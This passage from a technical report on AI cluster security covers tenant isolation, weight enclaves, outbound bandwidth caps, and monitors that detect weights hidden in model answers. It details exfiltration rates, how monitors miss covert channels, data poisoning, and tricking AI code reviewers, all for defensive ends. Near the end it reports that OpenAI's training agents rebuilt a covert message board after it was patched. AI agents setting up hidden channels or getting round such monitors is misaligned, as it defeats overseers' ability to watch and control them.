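| Separate clusters | Separate switches, and spare capacity in each cluster | Only what the clusters still share, such as monitoring or staff accounts |

Containers are the weakest choice for customers who do not know one another. They also allow one tenant to ruin another's network performance. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced an attack in which a tenant opened 100 connections through a shared network card. Another tenant's speed fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second, even though the cable had plenty of spare capacity. The card has only about two megabytes of memory for connection records, and the attacker's records pushed out the victim's.

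Giving each container its own virtual network card does not solve this, because virtual cards on the same physical card still share its memory. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) tested this setup on an NVIDIA BlueField-3, and the victim still lost 93.9% of its bandwidth. They used two small servers, so the loss in a real cloud could be different.

Wang and colleagues wrote software that limits how many connections each tenant can open, which reduced the loss in their test from 94.5% to 0.08%. The software needs no new hardware, so a provider can retrofit it. But part of it runs inside the tenant's own programs, where a determined tenant can bypass it. The operating system then applies a cruder limit. Wang and colleagues describe the software as a way to contain excessive use, not as a security boundary.

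Virtual machines separate tenants more strongly than containers do, but Nanos and colleagues still consider them a bad design when they are the only boundary. SecurityWeek's *Enhancing Data Center Security Without Sacrificing Performance* cites flaws that VMware had to patch in March 2025, which allowed an attacker to escape from a virtual machine.

Giving each tenant whole servers avoids both problems, because no two tenants share an operating system or a network card. This costs the startup that rents 64 GPUs nothing extra, since it can fill eight servers of eight GPUs each. But a customer who needs one GPU would leave seven idle. The provider could put that customer in a virtual machine and reserve whole servers for everyone else.

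Racks with NVLink complicate the choice because NVLink joins GPUs in different servers, which makes it another network to divide. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* explains that NICo can split one rack among tenants by putting their GPUs in separate NVLink partitions. NICo sets up the front-end network, InfiniBand and NVLink independently, and a tenant's server becomes available only when every network it needs reports the right settings. This is a sensible precaution, because a single open network leaves the server exposed.

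Separate clusters offer the most protection. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier laboratories rent whole bare-metal clusters and generally give the provider read-only access to the laboratories' own systems. These laboratories still need some network isolation, and SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* notes that this problem remains even when one customer rents an entire data centre. They also depend on the provider's management network and staff.

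The choice of how to separate tenants is hard to reverse. The provider in the worst audit case used vCluster's software, which gives each tenant its own Kubernetes control programs. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) says the provider ignored the company's advice to give each tenant separate servers. It calls the decision "cheap to make early and expensive to reverse later". vCluster sells the alternative it recommends, but its main example is persuasive. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, began by separating tenants on a shared Kubernetes cluster and later had to build its own Kubernetes service, which took years and a large team.

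### The DPU's default setting

SecurityWeek, in the opinion article that mentions VMware, calls a DPU "invisible and inaccessible to attackers". Whether that is true depends on a setting.

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* shows that BlueField DPUs ship in a mode that trusts the server's administrator, who can update the DPU's firmware or turn off its processor cores. This makes sense when one company owns everything, but on a bare-metal cloud the administrator is the tenant whom the DPU is supposed to restrict.

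Nanos and colleagues checked a handful of providers for an open link between the server and its DPU, and at least one provider had one. A tenant could use such a link to reach the software that enforces the provider's rules or to replace the DPU's operating system. The change would remain after the provider wiped the server, because the DPU has its own storage.

NVIDIA's zero-trust mode can close the link and block firmware updates from the server. A provider can switch it on in a DPU already in service, which requires a power cycle, and the tenant cannot switch it off. The provider should reinstall the DPU's software at the same time, in case an earlier tenant altered it. The provider can choose the mode's restrictions individually, so a test should check each one.

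Until recently, cloud providers used DPUs to control only the front-end network. NVIDIA's BlueField Astra extends this control to the back-end network by connecting the DPU directly to that network's cards in each Vera Rubin NVL72 server. The tenant can send data through these cards but cannot configure them. Astra needs connections inside the server, so a buyer has to choose it when ordering the server. It also makes each DPU a more valuable target, because an attacker who took over one could change the rules on both networks.

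### Encrypting the back-end network

Partitions restrict where packets can go, but they don't encrypt their contents. A talk at Netdev, a Linux networking conference, gives an example from everyday AI services. One server often processes a customer's prompt and sends the intermediate results, called the KV cache, to another server that writes the answer. The data crosses the network unencrypted, so someone who taps the cable, compromises a switch or has access as another tenant might read it.

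RDMA bypasses the operating system, so encryption software there cannot protect the traffic. The data has to be encrypted in the network hardware or before a program passes it to that hardware.

A builder can encrypt Ethernet traffic in hardware in several ways. MACsec encrypts each cable separately. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* warns that every switch then decrypts the data, so the operator has to trust every switch. IPsec can protect data all the way from one server's network card to another's. NVIDIA says its network cards can run IPsec, or a similar protocol called PSP, at up to 800 gigabits per second. Vera Rubin's back-end network is twice as fast per GPU, so a buyer should test with all the cards encrypting at once.

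A newer standard, Ultra Ethernet, includes its own encryption. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* reports that version 1.0 came out in June 2025 and that its security layer is incompatible with the earlier protocols. A builder therefore has to choose an encryption method before ordering network cards.

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes research on encrypting RDMA traffic in programmable switches, which might help owners whose network cards cannot encrypt it. The options above are all for Ethernet. Anyone buying InfiniBand should ask the supplier in writing what the equipment encrypts, and should not accept a list of access keys as an answer.

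Back-end encryption will probably add the most overhead to jobs whose GPUs exchange a lot of data, as Asad and Grunseid found with NVLink. It is most worthwhile on a shared cluster or on cables that leave a guarded room. It would not have prevented most of the problems SemiAnalysis found, because the testers mainly exploited badly configured services and did not need to intercept traffic.

### Clearing a server for the next tenant

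When a tenant leaves, its data may remain on the drives, in memory and in the network settings. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* sets out how NICo prepares the server for someone else:

1. It restarts the server from the provider's own cleaning system.
2. It moves the server from the tenant's network to an administrative one.
3. If the provider has enabled measured boot, it checks the record of what the server loaded.
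4. It erases the drives, checks the memory-overwrite setting and clears the InfiniBand configuration.
5. It restarts the server again and applies any waiting firmware settings.
6. It checks the server's parts against the inventory and returns it to the pool.

If erasing a drive fails, the server stays out of the pool. The memory check is weaker because it confirms only that the firmware is set to overwrite the memory during a restart and does not examine the memory afterwards. If the previous tenant altered the firmware, the memory might not be overwritten.

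Removing all power clears memory more reliably, because these chips lose their contents without it. NVIDIA lists this as an optional manual step. Its list of cleanup results has no separate entry for the GPUs' memory, which may hold another company's weights, so a provider should ask how and when that memory is cleared.

Reinstalling firmware is optional too. NICo's checklist compares the firmware version with the provider's standard one, but malicious firmware could report the expected version number. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the DPU's software and firmware between tenants, as a provider should already do with the server's other firmware.

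An operator in a hurry might use NICo's forced deletion, which removes the server from the records immediately. NVIDIA's *Force Deleting and Rebuilding Hosts* warns that this skips every cleaning step and that the old tenant's operating system may still be running. By default, it also does not wait for the DPU to confirm that it has stopped carrying the tenant's traffic. The provider should restrict the command to a few senior staff and keep any force-deleted server out of the pool until it has completed the normal cleanup.

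## Keeping model weights inside the cluster

Separating tenants protects customers from one another, but it doesn't stop a thief who already controls the laboratory's own servers. A state with years to work could get past the guards, firmware checks and confidential computing. The remaining defence is to make copying the weights out very slow. The SL5 draft does this by capping how much data per second can leave the weight enclave, the isolated part of the cluster that holds the weights.

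### What goes inside the enclave

Thiergart and colleagues put a system inside the enclave only if it has to read protected weights directly. This includes systems for training, inference and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. It also includes systems for interpretability research, which examines the numbers inside a model to find out how the model reaches its answers. The rest of the laboratory's work runs on a wider research network with no connection to the internet.

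| Zone | What runs there | Connections outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work on protected models | A slow link to the research network |
| Research network | Researchers' terminals, less sensitive models, experiments that AI models write | Encrypted links to the laboratory's other secure sites |
| Outside | Public services, suppliers, the internet | Unrestricted |

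Most daily work can be done on the research network, where the enclave's rules don't apply. A protected model could plan an experiment inside the enclave and send out the plan as text, which might take up a few kilobytes. A confined machine on the research network would run the experiment.

Limited bandwidth is a bigger problem for interpretability work. If a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, recording them all takes two megabytes per token, or two gigabytes for a 1,000-token document. Sending that over a link of one megabit per second would take more than four hours. Researchers would have to analyse the recordings inside the enclave and take out only a chart or a short table.

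The draft allows no public access to either secure zone, so a laboratory that wanted to sell access to a protected model would have to run that service under weaker rules or offer a less sensitive model instead.

### How new code enters

Nobody may write or edit code interactively inside the enclave. A researcher with a new analysis program would go through something like these steps:

1. The researcher writes the program on the research network and debugs it on a less sensitive model.
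2. Reviewers test it and look for ways it could leak data.
3. Someone other than the author signs the approved version with the laboratory's private key.
4. The enclave's servers and accelerators check the signature and refuse to run anything unsigned.
5. The program runs, and its results leave over the slow link.

This will frustrate researchers, because a bug that appears only on the protected model sends the program back to the first step, perhaps several times. Laboratories may be tempted to sign a general-purpose tool, such as an interpreter that runs whatever script it receives. Signing even one such tool would defeat the rule, because an intruder could then run any program through it.

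### Screening data from outside

Training data, prompts and software also have to enter the cluster, and any of them could carry an attack. An attacker might plant examples that teach a model a hidden behaviour, or write a file that tricks an AI code reviewer into approving malicious code. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to wait in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes automatic screening. People would then review all or a sample of what the screening flags.

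Sampling is probably unavoidable when people review training data. Suppose a laboratory brings in seven trillion tokens and screening flags only one in 10,000. Reviewers would then have 700 million tokens to read, or roughly 525 million words. At 250 words a minute, that would take about 35,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 people.

Because no screening reliably catches a sophisticated attacker's work, Thiergart and colleagues ask laboratories to fund better methods. In the meantime, they want a record of which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that staff can scan the data again when detectors improve. A record of where the data came from would also let staff remove everything from a source that turned out to be hostile.

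The connection used to bring data into the cluster should not also let data out. Ordinary file transfers send replies to confirm that data has arrived, and an intruder could hide information in those replies. One-way hardware at the staging area prevents this by letting data travel only into the cluster.

### Keys and two-person approval

The enclave should store its weights encrypted and release the key only to hardware that passes attestation. Anyone who can release the key elsewhere can leak the model. The draft therefore requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. At least one must be a specially vetted custodian, and cryptography should enforce the rule so that an administrator cannot bypass it.

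Splitting the key is one way to do this. The laboratory generates a random number A, as long as the key, and calculates

B = key XOR A,

where XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR to A and B recovers the key, but A or B alone is a random string that reveals nothing. If either holder loses their share, the key is gone, so a laboratory might prefer a scheme in which any three of five custodians can rebuild it. The rebuilding should happen inside protected hardware, because a key that appears on someone's laptop is no longer split.

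The number of custodians matters as much as the approval rule. Suppose any two custodians can approve a request, and each has an independent 2% chance of working for an attacker. With 20 custodians, there is a 33% chance that at least one is disloyal and a 6% chance that at least two are. With five custodians, those chances fall to about 10% and 0.4%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a spy who has recruited one custodian will look for a second.

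Two-person approval should also cover code signing, copies on portable media and any change to the outbound limit, but an emergency stop should need only one person. Approvers need time to read each request, because someone who sees 50 a day will soon approve them all by habit.

### Five staff tiers and the limits of private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

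| Tier | What the employee agrees to | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and monitoring | A detailed background form, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel, working under two-person approval | Interviews with the employee and with referees |
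| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.

The draft's rule on access to red zones is hard to reconcile with the need for few custodians. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. But the draft puts every terminal of the research network in a red zone, so a laboratory with 300 researchers would have to clear them all to SenL-5, the top tier, or escort them all day. The laboratory could separate the role of custodian from SenL-5 clearance, so that many people may enter red zones but only a few hold key shares.

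A company can collect forms and interview referees, but it can't search intelligence files or compel a foreign bank to release records. A spy with a prepared life story might pass every private check. Thiergart and colleagues call their screening tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, and doubt that this is enough for SL5. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign nationals to the same standard, or how far privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring.

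The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, in what appears to be a newer wording, offers two options. A formal partnership with a government gives the strongest assurance but may need new legislation. A laboratory acting alone can use the five tiers instead. Until a government agrees to help, a builder should assume that one vetted employee is disloyal and check that the other defences still hold.

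### The outbound limit

If all of the enclave's outgoing data passes through one device that physically cannot send more than a million bits per second, even an intruder who controls every server behind the device can't make it send data faster.

A limit on outbound data applies to every bit, whatever it encodes, so it keeps working during an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Most other defences work only if someone or something recognises the theft, and a skilled thief can disguise weights as ordinary traffic. The device that enforces the limit has to be independent of the servers it restricts, and nobody should be able to raise the limit remotely.

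The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the rate. For a one-terabyte model of one trillion weights, the results are:

| Outgoing data | Time to carry one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 10,000 tokens per second | 579 days |
| 10 million tokens per second | 14 hours |

The last two rows allow two bytes per token, roughly enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 100,000, which is a common size.

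A laboratory can also set the bandwidth limit according to how long it wants the weights to stay secret. For theft to take two years, it would divide the weights' eight trillion bits by 63 million seconds, which gives a limit of about 127 kilobits per second. At that rate, the link carries roughly 7,900 tokens per second. A person reads perhaps seven tokens per second, so this is enough text for more than 1,000 researchers reading continuously.

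A mass public service needs a much higher outbound limit. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day. At that rate, a hundred million users would receive about three terabytes a day, and a limit high enough for that traffic would let one terabyte out in eight hours. The outbound limit therefore suits internal use far better than mass public service.

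Even an internal service has to restrict how much data it sends out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves and combining many results into one. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count towards the limit.

### Compression on both sides

The table above assumes that the thief takes the weights as the laboratory stores them. But a thief could compress them further, because companies need compressed models to run quickly, while a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with entries from a short list of typical patterns, then repaired the damage by training the restored model further.

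Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. The restored model scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5% for the original. Random weights that went through the same repair scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the compressed file must have carried the knowledge. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

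A model with seven billion weights did worse. At 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received a twentieth as much repair training. The paper's larger figures, of 100-fold compression and above, are based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in a 70-billion-weight model, and nobody tested whether that model still worked.

If a trillion-weight model still worked when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, it would shrink to about 144 gigabytes. Stealing it would then take 13 days instead of 93 at one megabit per second, and 83 days instead of 579 at 10,000 tokens per second. A laboratory should therefore calculate its limit from the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief, because using the size of the file on its own disks would make the limit too generous.

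The laboratory can also compress the text it sends out. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model to predict a stronger model's text. The link then carries only corrections to the predictions, and a copy of the weaker model at the other end rebuilds the text. When the stronger model also rewrote its answers more briefly, they shrank to between 3% and 4% of their original size. An enclave could therefore send the same number of answers under a much tighter limit on outgoing data, provided the laboratory can accept the risk of keeping the weaker model outside.

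The same study also tested a more extreme method, in which the weaker model asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt at a problem and the stronger model sends back ten bits. This fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Most of that gain seems to come from the weaker model thinking for longer, since it did almost as well on most tests, and slightly better on two, when it answered its own questions. A builder should plan around the shorter answers and treat ten-bit answers as research.

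### Partial theft, extra exits and portable drives

A thief may not need the whole model. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. With low-rank adaptation, a common method, a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights might need an add-on of only 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the grid. If the same ratio held for a whole one-terabyte model, the secret part would be 3.2 gigabytes, which a thief could send out at one megabit per second in about seven hours. An outbound limit would therefore give little protection to the startup that adapts an open model for insurance claims. A laboratory has the same problem if a rival already holds an earlier version of its model and needs only the changes.

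Brown and colleagues tested a defence against a thief who steals a model's weights a piece at a time. The laboratory regularly rearranges the weights in a way that doesn't affect the model's answers, so pieces stolen on different days should not fit together. The researchers found that a standard calculation could realign the pieces. With brief training, they also made one stolen layer useful inside a smaller model. Relearning the full model from realigned layers was much harder, so the defence gives the thief some extra work, but builders shouldn't rely on it.

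An enclave can leak data quickly even if each machine in it is limited to a low rate. If each of 10,000 servers may send only 100 kilobits per second, together they can send a gigabit per second, which is enough to move a terabyte in 2.2 hours. A thief could also take a tenth of the weights from each of ten enclaves that hold the same model. The laboratory therefore needs a single limit on the total data leaving all the enclaves that hold a copy. That total has to include traffic through exits that people forget, such as management networks, log collectors, backup systems and the link that sends temperature readings to the cooling plant.

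Network limits don't stop a technician from carrying out a drive in a pocket. Encrypting drives helps if the key is kept elsewhere. Staff should also destroy failed drives on site, and guards should check equipment on its way out. The draft itself opens a large physical route out of an enclave by letting the laboratory carry out encrypted media when a transfer is too big for the link. Two-person approval matters more for these transfers than almost anywhere else, since one approved drive could hold the entire model.

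### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A public service has to send out a lot of text, so an intruder can hide weights in the answers. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a compromised server could encode pieces of the weights in which word it picks. The intruder then asks harmless questions from many accounts and collects the pieces from the answers.

Brown and colleagues published a formula for how long this takes. Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. The thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data each one receives. Putting their assumptions into the formula gives these times:

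| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The compression is more severe than any the study tested successfully, and the tenth used for images and sound is a rough guess. The rows still differ enough to guide a design. The enclave should send out only text, which a less sensitive model outside can turn into pictures or speech.

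*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to check the text. A model picks each word using random numbers that a program generates from a starting value, called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, an honest server should produce nearly the same answer again. The gateway logs the prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then repeats a secret random sample of the work and looks for words an honest server would be very unlikely to have chosen.

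The match is never perfect, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. A thief can hide data in those differences. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check still limited the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the text's information. This makes theft at least 200 times slower, so stealing what would have taken one day would take more than six months.

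The guarantee holds only if the checking server is trusted, nobody can alter the logs, and there is no other way out of the cluster. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to go inside an enclave. A private service could use the same check, which would catch faulty servers as well as dishonest ones.

The 2025 paper left open how to combine evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested one simple way to turn this check into an alarm, which was to sound it at the first word that the 2025 rules classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every stream of normal traffic and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

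Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers. Its score starts at 1, rises after each answer that contains a suspicious mismatch, and falls slightly after each one that doesn't. The size of each step depends on how often honest servers produce such mismatches. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. Because normal traffic doesn't raise the score on average, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs. That guarantee holds only while the model, its software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

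In tests with four models, the monitor caught every thief who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seed can tamper only where two words are almost tied, so the tampering looks much more like rounding. The monitor caught such a thief after a median of 85 answers on one model, but on another it missed one who was sending 0.03 bits per token. The tests stopped at 250 answers, which a busy service produces very quickly, so longer monitoring might do better.

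At 0.03 bits per token, a service that produces 10 million tokens a second would leak the compressed 144-gigabyte model in about 44 days. An internal service that produces 10,000 tokens a second would take about 120 years. The check and the outbound limit therefore work much better together than either alone. Neither protects small secrets, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, so the servers that generate answers should never be able to read the keys to stored copies of the weights.

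If the weights leave the cluster anyway, a hidden mark can help the laboratory trace them. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model to record where and when that copy existed. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

### What Anthropic says it has deployed

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 security controls, which also included requiring two people to approve access to weights and restricting staff computers to approved programs. The company designed the controls mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic said in the accompanying report that it may change the measures, or switch them off for a model that turns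 out not to need them.

This shows that a leading laboratory can run a large public service with some form of outbound limit, but not how long a theft would take. That depends on the limit, the compressed size of the model and the number of exits. The announcement is a year and a half old, so the limits may be tighter now. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the two studies on detecting hidden weights and the one on compressing answers, so the company is clearly interested in these methods, but the studies are not evidence that it uses them. Customers or regulators comparing laboratories should ask each one how many days its limit would delay a thief who has compressed the weights.

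### Training across several sites

Some companies want to train one model in several buildings because no single site has enough power. The SL5 draft makes this very hard by confining each enclave to one facility with no network link to another. Data that exceeds the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

Accelerators that train a model together have to keep exchanging the gradients used to adjust its weights. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full set of gradients is two terabytes. Sending it over a link of one megabit per second would take 185 days. A courier could carry it between sites in a day, but if a training step takes ten seconds, each site would take 8,640 steps between deliveries and the copies of the model would diverge.

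Reinforcement learning might work better, since many machines can run practice tasks on a slightly old version of the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates once a day on physical media, though they call the idea speculative. Perplexity's engineers delivered new weights within one cluster in 1.3 seconds, so daily delivery would greatly change how such training works.

The draft allows network links between the research networks at different sites. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, and any cable carrying enclave traffic runs along a protected route. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so a spy who finds a flaw in one manufacturer's product still can't read the data. The devices should use different keys and preferably different algorithms, because a weakness in a shared algorithm would affect both. If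 either device fails, the link has to stop. The draft leaves open how to provide spares without creating a way around the encryption.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link between enclaves from attack by a state. If the devices could, the rule might be relaxed and training across sites would become practical. Because this is uncertain, a company choosing land now should look for one site with enough power for its largest protected training run and use its other sites for inference, smaller models and research.

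### Copying the model's behaviour, and stealing the methods

The outbound limit does little against a distillation attack, which trains an imitation on the model's answers. A billion tokens of answers take up only two gigabytes, which a one-megabit-per-second link can carry in less than five hours. Brown and colleagues report that such copies typically perform much worse than the original. But they cite Carlini and colleagues, who recovered a model's exact final layer through queries alone.

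An operator can watch for suspicious patterns of questions, limit how much each customer asks, and hide the model's working notes, which are especially useful for training a copy. Closing the model to the public works better, but the answers that staff collect on the research network then become worth stealing, so the laboratory has to protect them as well.

An intruder may also use the model without removing it. Someone who controls the inference servers could have the model write attack software or solve research problems, and send out only the results. The laboratory needs to account for what its accelerators are doing, so that it can notice unexplained work even when very little data leaves the cluster.

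An enclave protects research methods least well, because a short document describing a method can cross even a one-megabit link in about a second. The layout also puts most research outside the enclave, on the network where staff and AI models run code that has not been fully reviewed. That network is isolated from the internet, which helps but does not stop a disloyal researcher. RAND's remedy is to divide up knowledge, and this has to start with the layout, by giving each project its own storage, accounts and rooms.

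## Testing a cluster and securing one already in service

A laboratory can buy all these protections and still start operating with one switched off. Most of the faults that let SemiAnalysis see other tenants' systems were mistakes of this kind. The best time to look for such mistakes is the few weeks before live work starts, when testers can break things without harming anyone's data.

### Four tests and their pass conditions

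The time limits in this table are suggestions, and a laboratory should set its own.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Compare every device with its reference measurements | Every device in the inventory reports, every measurement matches an approved value, and a server that staff altered on purpose gets no key |
| Search for one tenant's servers from another's | The testers find no servers, names or usage records belonging to the other tenant, and their own servers can still reach one another |
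| Try to send out a harmless marked file | The total leaving through all exits stays under the outbound limit, and an alarm reaches a person within 15 minutes |
| Remove one control | No single removal exposes weights or another tenant's data, and staff notice it within an hour |

The measurements have to cover every device because a spy needs to compromise only one. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a pass rate of 99.9% leaves ten unverified. A device that sends no report should count as a failure. Staff should also load an old, flawed firmware version on one server and confirm that the verifier withholds that server's disk key, since a broken verifier might approve everything.

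For the tenant test, the provider creates two accounts and gives the testers root access to the servers of one. The testers search for the other account's servers on the front-end, back-end and management networks, across NVLink, and in the shared storage and monitoring systems. They could find nothing because their search was faulty, so the provider should then put one of those servers in the testers' partition and check that they find it.

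A startup that rents GPUs can begin with a free program from SemiAnalysis that compares a cluster's software with a list of minimum safe versions. Nanos and colleagues say the comparison takes a few minutes and that they update the list daily. The program checks only what a customer can see, so the startup still has to ask about the provider's management network. The startup also needs the provider's permission before searching for other tenants.

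The marked file should contain random data, which does not compress, plus a pattern that the monitoring system is set to detect. The testers send it through every exit at once, including the log collectors and the link to the cooling plant. If the limit is 127 kilobits per second, no more than about 1.4 gigabytes should arrive outside in 24 hours. They then encrypt the file to hide the pattern and try again. The alarm may miss the encrypted copy, but the transfer rate must still stay within the limit. A tester should also try to carry the file past the guards on a drive. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for regular tests of this kind but lets each laboratory decide how often to run them.

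Removing a control shows whether the layers behind it work. The provider might disable a partition rule in the network card to see whether the switch still blocks the traffic, or give a tester one employee's password. The tests should include the provider's own maintenance key, because one such key gave root access to every server in a cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested. A design with eight layers needs eight tests to remove each layer individually and 28 more to remove each pair.

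These tests are good at finding wrong settings and missing rules. They would probably miss an unknown firmware flaw or a backdoor in a chip, because testers try only the attacks they have thought of. Hiring an outside team helps a little, since its members will think of different attacks.

### Testing while customers use the cluster

A provider can run most of the same tests on a cluster already in service. Reading measurements rarely disturbs a job, and the marked file contains nothing secret. The reference values should come from the supplier, not from a server already in use. Tests that remove controls are too dangerous to run near real customers' work, so the provider should first empty a few racks, cut them off from everyone else and load them with dummy weights.

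If the tests uncover an intruder, staff should copy the logs and the altered firmware before repairing anything, because a repair can destroy the evidence of what the intruder reached.

They should also repeat the test after each repair. Nanos and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI agents used a server for software packages as a message board during training. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI patched the server and cleared the messages. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board, using the names of directories instead of files.

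### What to repair first

An operator with a long list of faults should start with repairs that remove a lot of risk for little downtime. The downtimes below are rough planning figures and could differ considerably on a real cluster.

| Repair, in order | Downtime | Risk removed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close exposed management networks | Minutes to change switch rules; hours per rack to add cables | Tenants and outsiders reaching the management controllers | Controllers an intruder already controls, and access from their own servers |
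| Update known flaws | About six hours per server, in batches | Attacks that anyone can look up | Unknown flaws, and implants that survive the update |
| Set network keys | None to an hour | Servers impersonating others, false commands to switches | Unencrypted traffic, and mistakes in the central records |
| Separate tenants | Hours per tenant, over several weeks | One escape exposing many customers | Shared switches, monitoring and staff accounts |
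| Move weights into an enclave | Days to weeks for the section involved | Fast copying of the weights | Copies already stolen or forgotten, and small secrets |
| Replace hardware | Days per section, after months of waiting for delivery | Missing chip features, and implants in the old parts | Flaws in the new parts, and the limits of the building |

Securing the management networks comes first, partly because the other repairs depend on them. Operators often send firmware updates through the BMCs, so an intruder in a BMC could interfere with the next repair. When researchers at NVIDIA took over a server through its BMC, they found old firmware update files on the server's unencrypted disk, which helped them study the BMC further. An operator can delete such files the same day.

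Setting network keys requires little downtime, but a wrong entry can cut a tenant's servers off from one another. The operator should try the new settings on one small partition and run the tenant test there before applying them more widely.

Separating tenants takes longer because the provider needs empty servers to move each customer to. If the cluster has some, the provider can move one customer, clean the servers they left and use those for the next. In a full cluster, the provider would first have to stop accepting new customers until enough contracts end.

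A laboratory with valuable weights should change this order by putting a temporary cap on its existing outgoing links before it builds a proper enclave. Staff can set the cap in a day or so, while the enclave takes weeks. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways as an option for high-security sites. An intruder who controls the gateway could lift a cap set in software, but the cap would slow a theft until then.

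Moving the weights into the enclave does not secure copies that already exist elsewhere. Staff need to find old checkpoints, backups and researchers' private copies, then delete them or move them there too. They should also encrypt the weights with new keys, because an intruder may hold the old ones. If the logs contain signs that someone has already copied a model, the enclave will mainly help protect its successor.

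### Updating 10,000 GPUs

Installing one firmware fix across a large cluster is slow because the provider has to take working servers away from customers. All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers. Each server is out of use for six hours, with two hours for its jobs to finish or move, one to install the firmware and restart, and three for attestation and stress tests. The provider updates one batch, watches it for three days, then works through the rest day and night. The number of days until the last GPU is safe is

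3 + (10,000 ÷ GPUs per batch) × 6 ÷ 24.

| GPUs per batch | Capacity lost during the work | Days until the last GPU is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 15.5 |
| 400 | 4% | 9.25 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 4.25 |

The total loss is 60,000 GPU-hours, or $180,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, whatever the batch size. With larger batches, however, the provider needs spare capacity to house more customers at once.

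The start date can matter more than the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 400 to 1,000 saves less than four days, while waiting for the next monthly maintenance date adds about 15 days on average. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the providers they tested had an automated way to follow security announcements. Most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time from a flaw's publication to the first confirmed attack has fallen sharply since 2018, so a monthly cycle is hard to justify for serious flaws.

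The provider can also start by updating the servers that several tenants share. If those servers hold 1,000 of the GPUs, it could secure them in under four days, even in batches of 400.

The three-day wait is meant to catch a bad update. If the new firmware breaks 1% of GPUs, a first batch of 400 has a 98% chance of containing at least one failure. If it breaks 0.1%, that chance is only 33%, so the provider should keep watching for failures during later batches.

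While staff are updating the firmware, the verifier has to accept both the old and the new measurements. Staff should delete the old measurement on the day they finish. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall the flawed version and still pass attestation.

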